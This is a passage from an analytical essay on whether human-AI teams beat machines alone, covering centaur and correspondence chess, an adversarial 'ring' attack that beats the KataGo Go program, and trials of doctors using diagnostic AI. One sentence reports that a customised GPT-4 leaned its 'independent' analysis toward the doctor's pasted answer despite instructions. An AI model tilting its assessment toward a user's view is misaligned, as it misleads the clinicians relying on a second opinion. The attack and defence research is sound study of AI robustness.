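The next step was freestyle chess, in which anyone could enter with any combination of people and programs. The PAL Group of Abu Dhabi sponsored eight of these events, the PAL/CSS tournaments, on ChessBase's online server between 2005 and 2008. Entrants who consulted programs while playing became known as centaurs. According to Kasparov, a strong player with a fairly weak laptop was too good for Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess, at the first tournament. This would be synergy if Hydra was also stronger than either the player or the laptop alone, but Kasparov gives no scores.

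ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) identified the winning team, ZackS, as Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two amateurs from New Hampshire with American ratings of 1685 and 1398. They used three ordinary computers and four programs: Fritz, Shredder, Junior and Chess Tiger. In the final they won 2.5 to 1.5 against the Russian grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov and a colleague rated above 2600, both of whom also had computers. Some of their opponents were rated about 1,000 points higher. The Elo formula predicts that ZackS, playing without computers, would score about one point in every 300 games against such players. Some spectators suspected that Kasparov was secretly helping them, which he denied.

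### Did the better process win?

Kasparov concluded that "weak human + machine + better process" had beaten a strong computer alone and, more remarkably, a strong human with a machine and an inferior process. By "process" he meant the amateurs' skill at getting their computers to look deeply into positions. De Cremer and Kasparov (2021) repeated the claim in *Harvard Business Review* as a lesson about how people and machines should work together.

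One open tournament can't support such a general lesson. ZackS won the four-game final by one point. If two equally good teams draw half their games, one or the other will win a four-game match 73% of the time. ZackS had also come through a qualifier and the earlier rounds, so its victory did not rest on four games alone, but nobody would have written about its process if another team had won.

Nobody measured the process either. Kasparov inferred from the result that it was better, but the teams also differed in their programs, hardware and opening preparation. To find out what Cramton and Stephen contributed, someone would have had to enter the same three computers without them.

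Amateurs did not keep winning in the later tournaments. Zorchamp won the second with Hydra, the machine that had looked outclassed in the first. Vasik Rajlich, who wrote the program Rybka, won the third and the sixth.

There is better evidence for a narrower version of Kasparov's claim, that being good at chess does not make someone good at centaur chess. In *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage*, Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023) compared players' results in the two forms and found the abilities unrelated, or even negatively related. A grandmaster has more reason than an amateur to trust her own judgement over the program's, which is a handicap once the program is better.

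### Were the teams better than programs alone?

Two sets of measurements compare centaurs with programs playing alone. One, in the computer scientist Kenneth Regan's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (2013), is based on the moves themselves. Regan took 850 performances from the eight PAL/CSS tournaments and 849 by unaided programs from the same years. Each performance consisted of at least 100 moves by one entrant, either in one event or in ten games of a longer match between programs. He used Stockfish 4, a program newer than any the entrants could have used, to evaluate every position.

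If centaurs and programs had played equally well, each would have filled about half of any list of the best performances. In the ranking by how often entrants chose Stockfish's preferred move, centaurs took 8 of the top 10 places, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100. In the ranking by average error (how much worse the chosen moves were by Stockfish's estimate), they took slightly less than half of the top places.

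The two results are compatible. Suppose a centaur matches Stockfish on 70 moves in 100 and loses 0.05 of a pawn on each of the other 30, while a program matches it on 60 and loses 0.03 on each of the other 40. The centaur agrees with Stockfish more often but has a higher average error, 0.015 of a pawn per move against 0.012. People who mostly follow their programs and occasionally make a larger mistake would produce this pattern.

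Average error is closer to what decides games than how often a player's moves match a program's. A team that compares several programs will tend to play the moves most of them rank highest, so it will match another program more often whether or not those moves are better. But the comparison of errors put the centaurs at a disadvantage, because the programs with the lowest errors came mostly from a series of test matches in which they had two hours for their first 40 moves, while the freestyle players had 60 to 90 minutes for the whole game plus 15 to 30 seconds a move. Regan's analysis therefore leaves open whether the centaurs or the programs played better.

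The other measurement comes from game results in the Freestyle Battle 2014, an online tournament in which 30 entrants all played one another. Before each round, entrants decided whether to play as a centaur or let a program play alone. Arno Nickel, the tournament director and a correspondence grandmaster, reported in *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014) that centaurs led programs by 53.5 to 42.5 after 18 of the 29 rounds.

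| Centaurs' results | Games | Won | Drawn | Lost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All games against programs | 96 | 24 | 59 | 13 | 56% |
| With White | 54 | 20 | 30 | 4 | 65% |
| With Black | 42 | 4 | 29 | 9 | 44% |
| Against Cryptic | 30 | 4 | 22 | 4 | 50% |
| Against all other programs | 66 | 20 | 37 | 9 | 58% |

The centaurs' score of 56% corresponds to a lead of 40 rating points. But they played White, which has a small advantage from moving first, in 54 of the 96 games. Giving both colours equal weight reduces the lead to about 31 points, and with so few games the 95% confidence interval includes zero.

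Nickel concluded that the centaurs' strength lay mainly in exploiting an opening advantage, because 20 of their 24 wins came with White. But 9 of the programs' 13 wins also came with White. It is fairer to compare how centaurs and programs scored with the same colour. With White, centaurs scored 65% and programs scored 56%. Centaurs also did nine points better with Black, so the figures don't show that their advantage was confined to one colour.

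In Nickel's figures for each program, centaurs had no lead over Cryptic, a private program that ran on machines with 16 and 20 processor cores, far more than most entrants had. Their whole lead came from games against Stockfish, Houdini and Komodo. This is consistent with stronger hardware cancelling out the human contribution, though thirty games are too few to prove it. Entrants also chose when to use a program alone, often because they were busy that evening, and people had prepared the programs' opening moves, so the comparison was between more and less human involvement.

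A team called Intagrand, led by the English player Anson Williams, won the Freestyle Battle 2014 with 20.5 points out of 29 (The Week in Chess, *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014*, 2014). The final standings do not separate centaurs' games from programs', so they cannot be used to update Nickel's count. Three years later, a program called Zor won another freestyle tournament, the Ultimate Challenge, and the best centaur came third. This was the opposite of the 2014 result, but it was only one tournament, and the hardware was unequal.

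### What the person did

Nickel's report explains what a person could contribute in 2014. Centaurs prepared openings that suited their programs or exposed weaknesses in an opponent's. They decided which positions deserved more time, compared programs when they disagreed, and chose between moves that a program rated equal.

One game from the tournament shows how directing a program could help. Erdogan Günes, playing Black, had a winning queen check on move 34, but his programs rated the position as a draw and he exchanged pieces instead. When Nickel tested the position afterwards, Houdini took 80 minutes to rate the winning move even slightly above the alternatives, while Stockfish took three minutes. But if someone played the check and the next few obvious moves on the board, Stockfish needed only about half a minute to find the rook sacrifice that makes the attack work. Günes spent three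 and a half minutes on his move, so he had time to find the win this way. Nickel thought Günes had "too much faith in the engines".

His opponent, William Fuller, was running a different program, Komodo, and so noticed the winning move while he waited. A second program can supply the independent opinion a team needs, provided that a person or a machine can identify when to consult it.

People also made mistakes that no program would make. Molina (2014), in *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders*, listed five games from the tournament in which a blunder clearly changed the result. In three of them, a player entered the wrong move or let the mouse slip. In a fourth, an engine bug caused the blunder. In ten more games, the effect of a blunder, bug or premature resignation was less certain. Nickel added that centaurs lost time operating their programs, while a program playing alone could use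 its opponent's thinking time without interruption.

### How programs took over the work

Software has since taken over most of these jobs. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), Jon Edwards describes the tools players now have. Edwards won the 32nd world championship in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use programs freely. For openings, he lists a Chinese database that evaluates every move and online records of the positions other users have analysed. For endgames, tablebases give the correct result for every position with up to seven pieces. In the middlegame, programs such as Leela and Stockfish now evaluate positions with neural networks, which have learned much of the positional understanding that people used to supply.

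Choosing between programs was the job that best suited ZackS's amateurs. The economist Tyler Cowen had earlier promoted centaur chess as a model for future work. In Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024), he writes that programs became so strong that choosing between them stopped making sense for years. He says it has become useful again because programs now work on quite different principles, but a program makes the choice. His example is a system that Tom Zahavy and colleagues built from up to ten versions of AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, each trained to play differently. When one approach failed, the system turned to another. It played better than AlphaZero alone and did better on puzzles devised to confuse chess programs, so combining different approaches still helped even though no person did the combining.

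Long-term planning may be the last thing people can still contribute. Edwards gives two examples from before chess programs used neural networks. In one, programs favoured castling because it won a pawn, although it led to an endgame in which the defender could block all progress. Edwards found a rook move that led to a win too far ahead for the programs to find. In the other, against the Russian correspondence champion Evgeny Lobanov in 2017, he prepared a bishop move that seems at first to lose a piece, and confirmed it with a computer.

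Edwards's newer example, from the championship final that began in 2020, ended in a draw. He manoeuvred behind a fixed wall of pawns against Sergey Osipov, believing he would win if he could make Osipov push one particular pawn far enough. By his count, it took 37 moves to force the pawn forward one square. Forcing it another square would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and a player can claim a draw after 50 such moves. Carter (2023), in *GM Jon Edwards 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*, quotes him as saying that computers "remain miserable planners". He may be right that they miss such plans, but this plan did not win the game.

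### Was the centaur period bound to be short?

In a comment reproduced in *Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018), the writer Gwern Branwen argues that people were bound to become a liability in chess, because there was never any reason for chess programs to stop improving. He calls it irresponsible to have held up centaurs, teams of a person and a program, as a reason not to worry about machines replacing workers. He estimates that centaurs were superior in chess for barely a decade, and that the period would have been shorter if companies had not abandoned research on computer chess after Deep Blue. For the board game Go, he puts the period at a year at most.

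A person can improve on the machine's play only where it errs, so she has fewer chances to help as the program gets better. But apart from the occasional slip, she does harm only if she overrules the program for bad reasons or uses up its time. As late as 2017, Kasparov told Cowen he was confident that a centaur with the right operator could still beat the strongest computers.

One commenter objected that chess and Go are poor evidence about other human work, because both players see everything and the legal moves are limited. Gwern replied that Cowen and Kasparov should not then have generalised from chess when it suited them. That is a fair criticism of Cowen and Kasparov, but it doesn't answer the objection. Chess programs came to match what their human partners added because everything relevant is on the board, whereas the information available about a patient or an election is incomplete.

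Correspondence chess is the best evidence that people no longer add much. The players are skilled, have time to think, and rarely slip. Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship by three points in the 1960s, but almost nobody has won a game in recent finals.

| Final | Games finished | Drawn | Won by either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32nd (2020–2022) | 136 | 119 | 17 |
| 33rd (2022–2025) | 136 | 126 | 10 |
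| 34th (began December 2024) | 54% of 105 by August 2026 | All | None |

The figures for the 32nd final come from *32nd ICCF WC statistics*, a count posted on Chess.com. One player lost 13 of the 17 decisive games, apparently by abandoning them in reasonable positions. Of the 120 games that didn't involve him, 116 were draws. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) counted just one ordinary win among those games. Edwards won the title with two victories, one against the player who lost 13 games and the other after an opponent recorded the wrong move.

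In the *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, the official report to the sport's governing body, Tani (2025) recorded 126 draws and ten wins in the 33rd final. All ten wins resulted from the death of the former champion Aleksandr Dronov during the tournament, and his opponents in those games shared the world title. The other six finalists had drawn with him, so they did not share the title. In the next year's report, Tani (2026) wrote that every finished game in the 34th final had been a draw.

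In a forum thread, Uski's *ICCF World Championship 33 Final* (2023), one commenter said he believed that all the finalists checked their moves with Stockfish. He would not be surprised, he said, if the only win came from someone miscopying a program's move.

### What the draws can hide

These draws do not necessarily show that people add nothing. Every finalist in correspondence chess can use programs, so the finals compare centaurs with other centaurs and never with a program alone. If all the players contributed equally to their teams, they would still draw.

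Draws may also hide a real difference in strength. Chess is probably a draw when both sides play well enough, so once a program reaches that level, even a stronger team can't beat it. Suppose a centaur wins two games in 100 against a program, loses one and draws the rest. They would have to play about 2,300 games for a four-in-five chance of detecting that advantage at the usual level of statistical significance, and a championship final has fewer than 140.

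According to The Spectator, the Top Chess Engine Championship avoids too many draws by starting games from risky, unbalanced openings, where one side is already under pressure. A 2025 forum thread, *ICCF tries to value draws*, mentions a trial correspondence tournament with the same kind of openings. In his open letter *Correspondence Chess*, Nickel objected to a draw rate of 80–90% and proposed different scores for different kinds of draw. These changes would separate the players, but they would still only compare human-engine teams with each other.

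The missing test is a long match between centaurs and the same program playing alone, with identical hardware and equal time. None of the events above met those conditions. In such a match, the organisers would choose unbalanced openings and reveal them only at the start, so that the humans could not prepare for them. Each centaur would play every opening twice, once from each side, to cancel out the advantage of the better side.

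Smaller leads take more games to detect. If half the games were drawn, a test would need about 300 games for a four-in-five chance of detecting a 40-point rating lead like the one in 2014, and about 4,700 for the same chance of detecting a 10-point lead. Thirty centaurs could play 4,700 games in total if each played about 160.

Two further comparisons would show where any difference came from. In one, an operator would enter the program's first choice every time, which would measure how much entry errors and lost time affect results. In the other, the lone program would run on twice as much hardware, to show how a person's contribution compares with that of extra computing power. The organisers should also record every move on which a centaur overruled the program, and later check those moves with a stronger program given far more time. That would show whether correct overrides outnumbered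 mistaken ones, even in drawn games.

No one has yet run such a match, but centaurs probably had a small advantage over programs on ordinary hardware until about 2014. There is no good evidence that they still have one, and if they do, it is too small to win games at the top of correspondence chess.

### The blind spot in Go

Results from Go show that a far stronger machine can still make mistakes that a person could see. Go programs overtook the best human players in 2016 and 2017. In 2023, Wang, Gleave and colleagues reported in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that they had trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings, although it played ordinary Go so badly that amateurs could beat it.

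The winning method was to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, and then to surround the ring. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. A reasonably good human player can see the danger well before that. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the method and, without computer help, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program.

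This contradicts Gwern's estimate that people could add something in Go for only a year. A person helping KataGo could have saved games it was about to lose, at least against an opponent who knew the trick. But people had played against such programs for years without exposing the weakness, until another program found it. The pattern hardly ever arises in ordinary games, so the same person would have had almost nothing to correct in them, and an average score over those games would have shown no human contribution.

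KataGo's developers responded by adding such positions to its training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested that defence and two others: repeatedly training the program against new attackers, and replacing its neural network with one of a different design. Some of the defences stopped the original attack, but none withstood attackers newly trained to beat them. Most of the successful attacks were again variations on the ring.

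## Do doctors ignore good advice or follow bad advice?

Doctors are much closer in skill to diagnostic programs than chess players are to chess programs, and they often know things about a patient that the program does not. A doctor and a program therefore have more to gain from working together than a chess player and a program do, but they also often do worse than the better of the two alone. Some researchers conclude that doctors ignore good advice, and others that they follow bad advice. It matters which is right, because persuading doctors to trust AI more would reduce the first problem but worsen the second.

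Many medical trials cannot settle the question because they only compare doctors who have AI with doctors who don't. Unless the researchers also test the AI alone, a trial can show augmentation but not synergy.

### Radiologists who underweighted the AI

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence of ignored advice. In its experiment, 227 professional radiologists diagnosed old cases from Stanford's hospital. Depending on the experimental condition, they saw the chest X-ray alone, with the patient's clinical history, with the AI's predictions, or with both. The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 program that gives a probability for each of several abnormalities. It had no access to the clinical histories. Most of these abnormalities have no definitive test, so the researchers took the average opinion of five experienced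 chest radiologists as the right answer.

Of the 227 doctors, 159 read each patient's X-ray once. Another 33 read each X-ray four times, once in each condition, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the earlier ones. The other 35 read each X-ray first without the AI and then with it. For the last two groups, Agarwal and colleagues could compare the same doctor's opinion of the same patient with and without the AI's advice.

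The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. An ideal combination of the AI's prediction and a radiologist's own opinion would have been more accurate than 86% of them. But the radiologists did not improve on average when they saw the predictions, so the AI produced neither augmentation nor synergy. Their probabilities moved about 18% closer to the AI's but no closer to the experts' diagnoses. Seeing the clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%.

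General distrust does not seem to be the reason. Only 16% of the participants thought the AI was inaccurate, and paying them for accuracy made no significant difference. To see how they weighed the advice, Agarwal and colleagues fitted the formula

log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(own odds).

The odds are the probability that the patient has the condition divided by the probability that the patient doesn't. The strength of the evidence is how many times more often the AI gives such a prediction to patients with the condition than to patients without it. If the AI's evidence and the radiologist's own opinion are independent, the correct weights are *b* = 1 for the AI's evidence and *d* = 1 for the radiologist's opinion. The estimates were *b* = 0.26 and *d* = 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of its correct weight and gave their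 own opinion nearly its full weight.

Suppose a radiologist thinks a patient has a 20% chance of a condition, and the AI makes a prediction that is eight times as common among patients with the condition as among those without it. If the AI's evidence is entirely new to her, she should raise her estimate to 67%. With the estimated weights, she raises it only to 34%.

The radiologists made a second mistake, which looks more like following bad advice. They treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. If the AI is responding to a shadow that the radiologist has already taken into account, its prediction gives her no new information and she should stay at 20%, but she moves to 34%.

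An AI's prediction can be reassuring even when it is higher than the share of patients who have the condition. Suppose 15% of patients have a condition and the AI gives one patient a 30% chance of having it. If the AI usually gives 60% to X-rays that look as suspicious to the radiologist as this one does, she should lower her estimate. When the AI gave probabilities between 20% and 60%, the radiologists on average raised their estimates when they should have lowered them.

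Agarwal and colleagues sorted the readings by how the radiologists should have responded. Error here is the gap between the stated probability and the right answer, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| What the AI's prediction deserved | Share of readings | Change in error after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| At least as much weight as it seemed to | 25% | −0.095 |
| Less weight than it seemed to | 52% | +0.032 |
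| A change in the opposite direction | 23% | +0.042 |

Weighted by their shares, the three effects add up to about +0.002. The average is roughly zero because large gains and losses cancel out. The same radiologists gave too little weight to good advice on some X-rays and too much to misleading advice on others.

### Why one reader did better than two

Agarwal and colleagues then calculated how X-rays should be assigned. They considered rules that use the AI's prediction to give each case to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who can see the prediction.

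When the AI gives a probability near zero, seeing it makes radiologists more accurate. They are still less accurate than the AI alone, because they move only part of the way towards its answer. When the AI gives a middling probability, radiologists are more accurate than the AI, and seeing its prediction makes them less accurate.

The best rule for dividing cases between radiologists and the AI depends on how much a missed diagnosis costs compared with a radiologist's time. For airspace opacity, a clouding of the lung, the AI should decide almost every case if a miss costs less than $100. Even if a miss costs far more, radiologists should read only about 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. If radiologists combined the AI's prediction with their own information correctly, then at $10,000 per miss the AI would instead decide 21% of cases alone, and radiologists would read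 the rest with its help.

Nobody has tried this rule in a hospital. Radiologists might read X-rays differently if they knew they were getting only the ones the AI was unsure about. The rule also applies to one abnormality at a time, while a radiologist checks an X-ray for many. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether their result holds for generative AI, which can discuss a case instead of just giving a probability.

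### Doctors with a language model

An early trial with GPT-4 seemed to show doctors ignoring much better advice. In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six difficult cases (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). All of them could use their usual resources, and half could also use GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

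The doctors may never have received answers as good as those that scored 92%, so this doesn't show that they rejected them. The researchers had carefully developed a prompt for the model and gave it each complete case, while the doctors wrote their own questions. Doctors may have asked poor questions, stuck to their first idea, or dismissed correct suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, notes that the trial tested none of these explanations.

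Only two of the 19 points for each case were for the final diagnosis. Most of the others were for naming plausible alternatives and listing the findings for and against each, which may favour a model that writes thorough answers quickly. GPT-4's score of 92% therefore does not mean that it diagnosed 92% of the patients correctly.

A later trial, reported in *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), used the same cases and scoring but made sure that doctors saw the model's own analysis. Seventy doctors pasted whole cases into a customised version of GPT-4, which produced its own assessment. It could then compare this with the doctor's assessment and comment on where they disagreed. Some doctors saw the model's answer first, and others had to answer before consulting it.

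Doctors scored 75% with conventional resources, 85% when the AI answered first and 82% when they answered first. The AI alone scored 90% according to the paper's abstract, but 87% according to its results section. By either figure, doctors working with the AI clearly outperformed those using conventional resources but did not outperform the AI alone.

In Goh and colleagues' trial, access to the model narrowed an 18-point gap between the doctors and GPT-4 by about two points. In the new trial, doctors who saw the AI's answer first narrowed a gap of 12 or 15 points by ten. This suggests that many doctors in the earlier trial failed to get good advice from the model, and that fewer ignored good advice. The evidence is indirect, because the two trials had different participants and took place a year apart.

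When doctors answered first, seeing the AI's response seldom made their answers worse. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. However, the AI's second opinion was not always independent. The researchers saw signs in the transcripts that its analysis leaned towards the answers the doctor had pasted in, although its instructions were to analyse the case before considering those answers.

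### Later trials and pooled results

Other trials from 2025 and 2026 had mixed results, and most provide little evidence about synergy. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* found an improvement with AI, for example, while a trial in rheumatology found none.

| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 as a chatbot | 74% | 76% | 92% |
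| Customised GPT-4, AI answers first | 75% | 85% | 87% or 90% |
| Customised GPT-4, doctor answers first | 75% | 82% | 87% or 90% |
| Simulated primary care | 65% | 75% | – |
| Rheumatology | 35% | 33% | – |

The first three rows give scores for reasoning, and the last two give the share of cases with a correct diagnosis. In the primary care trial, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a diagnosis counted as correct if it was among the doctor's top three. Independent judges also assessed the AI's own diagnoses, but the AI produced them during doctors' consultations, so this did not test the AI working alone.

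The rheumatology figures come from Kremer and colleagues' ALLIANCE trial, which Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) summarises without giving a score for the AI alone. The 82 doctors diagnosed each case, consulted either a certified AI system or ordinary search tools, and then answered again. With AI, their accuracy rose from 22% to 33%, but doctors with ordinary tools improved just as much, from 23% to 35%. The AI did save time, with doctors taking 94 seconds per case instead of 206.

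AI has also helped doctors decide what to do after a diagnosis. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors planned patients' care in five cases. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a 2026 review, GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points but added about two minutes per case. The researchers also tested the model alone, and it did about as well as the doctors who used it, so this was augmentation without synergy. In radiology, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* found that a model's plain advice raised doctors' accuracy by five points, but the gain was not statistically significant. The study compared doctors with and without advice, so it could show only augmentation.

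Tretow and colleagues pooled 42 studies of doctors with and without language models, covering January 2020 to June 2026. Yesil Science's *AI helps doctors make slightly better diagnoses* (2026) reports an average effect of *g* = 0.22 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.27). This is a small augmentation effect, about a third of the 0.64 that Vaccaro and colleagues found across all subjects. The pooled comparison did not include AI alone, so it doesn't measure synergy.

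Records from ordinary practice are even harder to interpret. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* describes 102,059 online primary care visits in which clinicians saw the AI's suggestions before choosing a diagnosis. They chose the AI's top diagnosis 61% of the time. The agreement could mean that they recognised good advice, that they followed whatever the AI suggested, or that most diagnoses were obvious.

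### Following wrong suggestions

The best-known evidence that doctors follow bad advice comes from *Automation Bias in Mammography*, published in 2023. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious mammograms looked, using a standard scale called BI-RADS. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed an AI had produced. After ten practice mammograms with correct suggestions, they rated 40 more, 12 of which had wrong suggestions.

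| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% | 71% |

Radiologists in all three groups were far less accurate when the suggestion was wrong, though the most experienced resisted wrong suggestions best. We can't tell from these figures how many mistakes the suggestions caused, because the figures don't include readings of the same mammograms without suggestions. There was no real AI to test alone, but the researchers had made the suggestions correct on 28 of the 40 mammograms, so anyone who copied them all would have scored 70%.

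The overall scores in the last column, which follow from the other two, show that the less experienced groups did worse than if they had copied every suggestion. The inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating on only about two of the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions and rejected about six of the 28 right suggestions, so they lost more than they gained by departing from the suggestions. Doctors therefore ignored plenty of good advice even in this experiment, which researchers usually cite as evidence that they follow bad advice.

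Experience also mattered in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine doctors read brain scans from 20 cases with and without AI. When the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced doctors rated the scan as completely normal in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced doctors rated it as normal in 19 of 30 readings both times. With only three doctors at each level, one unusual doctor could have changed the pattern. These results cover only scans that the AI got wrong, so they can't show whether the doctors would have beaten the AI overall.

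Doctors can follow a wrong suggestion even when they have read the image correctly. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* gave trainee radiologists breast images with misleading estimates of cancer risk. In 19% of the cases that they put in the right category, the trainees still changed their plan for the patient to match the wrong estimate. This is over-reliance in the strict sense, because they had the right answer and dropped the plan that followed from it. Since the study was about wrong advice, this result also doesn't show whether the team would beat the AI.

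### When outcomes contradict the AI

Doctors might learn that an AI is wrong if they can see how their patients fare. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two experiments with 223 self-described doctors in total. Each treated 60 imaginary patients for an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. For each patient, the doctor decided whether to give the drug and then learned whether the patient recovered.

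The classification had no bearing on recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without it. At the end, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. Vinas and colleagues took the correct rating to be the difference between the two recovery rates, which was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

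| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Less sensitive" patients |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: gave the drug | 89% | 56% |
| Experiment 1: rated effectiveness (correct: 50) | 69.5 | 51 |
| Experiment 2: gave the drug | 78% | 37% |
| Experiment 2: rated effectiveness (correct: 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

In the first experiment, withholding the drug cut a patient's chance of recovery by 50 percentage points. On average, withholding it resulted in between six and seven fewer recoveries among the 30 patients labelled less sensitive, and between one and two fewer among the other 30.

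The ratings near 70 are close to the recovery rate of patients who took the drug, so some doctors may have rated how often treated patients recovered instead of how much the drug helped. But this would not explain why doctors rated the drug about 20 points lower for patients with the other label, who recovered just as often.

The doctors failed to learn from the outcomes. They had no medical knowledge of the disease, so they were not giving up a correct diagnosis of their own. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the AI could have been sensible at first, since nobody had told the doctors whether it was reliable and they had little other information. The AI was fictitious, so the researchers could not test it alone. The result is therefore evidence that feedback may not be enough to correct trust in a bad classification, but it does not measure how much such trust harms a real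 medical team's performance.

### Counting both kinds of error

Studies disagree partly because the AI is wrong more often in some experiments than in others. Suppose a doctor rejects 30% of the correct advice that contradicts her and accepts 60% of the wrong advice. If the AI is right in 90 of their 100 disagreements, she makes 27 errors by ignoring good advice and 6 by following bad advice. If researchers plant more mistakes, so that the AI is right in only 50, she makes 15 errors by ignoring good advice and 30 by following bad advice. Her habits are the same in both experiments, but the first would suggest that she trusts the AI too little and the second that she trusts it too much.

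To tell whether doctors ignore good advice or follow bad advice, researchers would have to count both kinds of error on the same cases, using a real AI that makes its usual mistakes at their usual rate. They would need the doctors' answers without AI, the AI's answers, and the doctors' final answers with AI. If doctors see the AI's answer before forming an opinion, researchers can have the same doctors read the cases with and without AI, weeks apart, as Agarwal and colleagues did. A control group should also take a second look without AI, because the rheumatology trial shows how much doctors can improve just by reconsidering with ordinary tools.

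Campagner and colleagues reanalysed seven clinical data sets, five of which used simulated machines. In six of the seven, doctors more often kept a wrong answer despite good advice than gave up a right answer after bad advice. By this rough count, ignoring good advice seems to be the more common error in such settings, though doctors make both.

### Dividing the work in breast screening

The MASAI trial of breast screening in Sweden avoided some of these problems by using AI to decide how much attention each mammogram got. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* lists three ways to use AI in screening: to replace one of two radiologists, to sort mammograms by risk, or to advise the radiologist who reads them. MASAI combined sorting with advice.

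The researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is usual in Sweden. In the other group, an AI first scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist read those with lower scores, and two read those with the highest. These radiologists could see the AI's scores and, on riskier mammograms, its marks on suspicious areas.

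In *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025, Veronica Hernström and colleagues reported that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the control group. False alarms were about equally common, at 1.5% and 1.4%, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings. Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. But in *The Lancet* in 2026, Jessie Gommers and colleagues reported that the AI group also had slightly fewer cancers found between screenings, 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76. This showed that screening with AI was not meaningfully worse than the old method by that measure.

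MASAI is strong evidence that a team with AI can match or beat two radiologists while doing less work. But the trial never tested the AI alone, so it shows augmentation and not synergy. It also did not separate the effects of sorting and advice. Radiologists might have found the extra cancers because of the AI's marks, or because they looked harder at mammograms they knew to be high-risk. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that radiologists can unconsciously change how readily they flag an abnormality when sorting gives them a pile with more cancers than usual. To tell these effects apart, a trial would need one group with sorting but no marks and another with marks but no sorting.

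### Losing practice

A doctor who always works with AI may become worse at working without it. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* on 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to mark possible polyps on the video during colonoscopies. The researchers looked only at colonoscopies that the doctors did without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% in the three months after.

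The doctors may have come to rely on the AI to point out polyps. But the comparison was not randomised, and the patients or the doctors' workload might have changed over those months. The study measured doctors' performance without AI and did not test the AI alone, so it shows neither augmentation nor synergy.

Loss of skill could still weaken a team while the AI is switched on. In the earlier example, the machine is right on 80 cases of 100 and the person on 70, with unrelated errors. If the person's accuracy falls to 64, the opportunity (cases only she gets right) shrinks from 14 to 12.8, and the risk (cases only the machine gets right) grows from 24 to 28.8. She is then right in 31% of their disagreements instead of 37%, so she has less to contribute and more reason to defer. If she loses skill mainly because she stops looking for what the machine misses, the opportunity will shrink much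 faster.

Not everyone thinks lost skills will matter. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, quotes Nabil Chehade, a surgeon who once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Surgeons later found ways to handle many such complications without opening it. The comparison is reassuring only if AI also learns to handle the cases in which doctors now correct it. Until it does, the skills doctors use to make those corrections are the most important ones for a team to keep.

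### The legal risk of disagreeing

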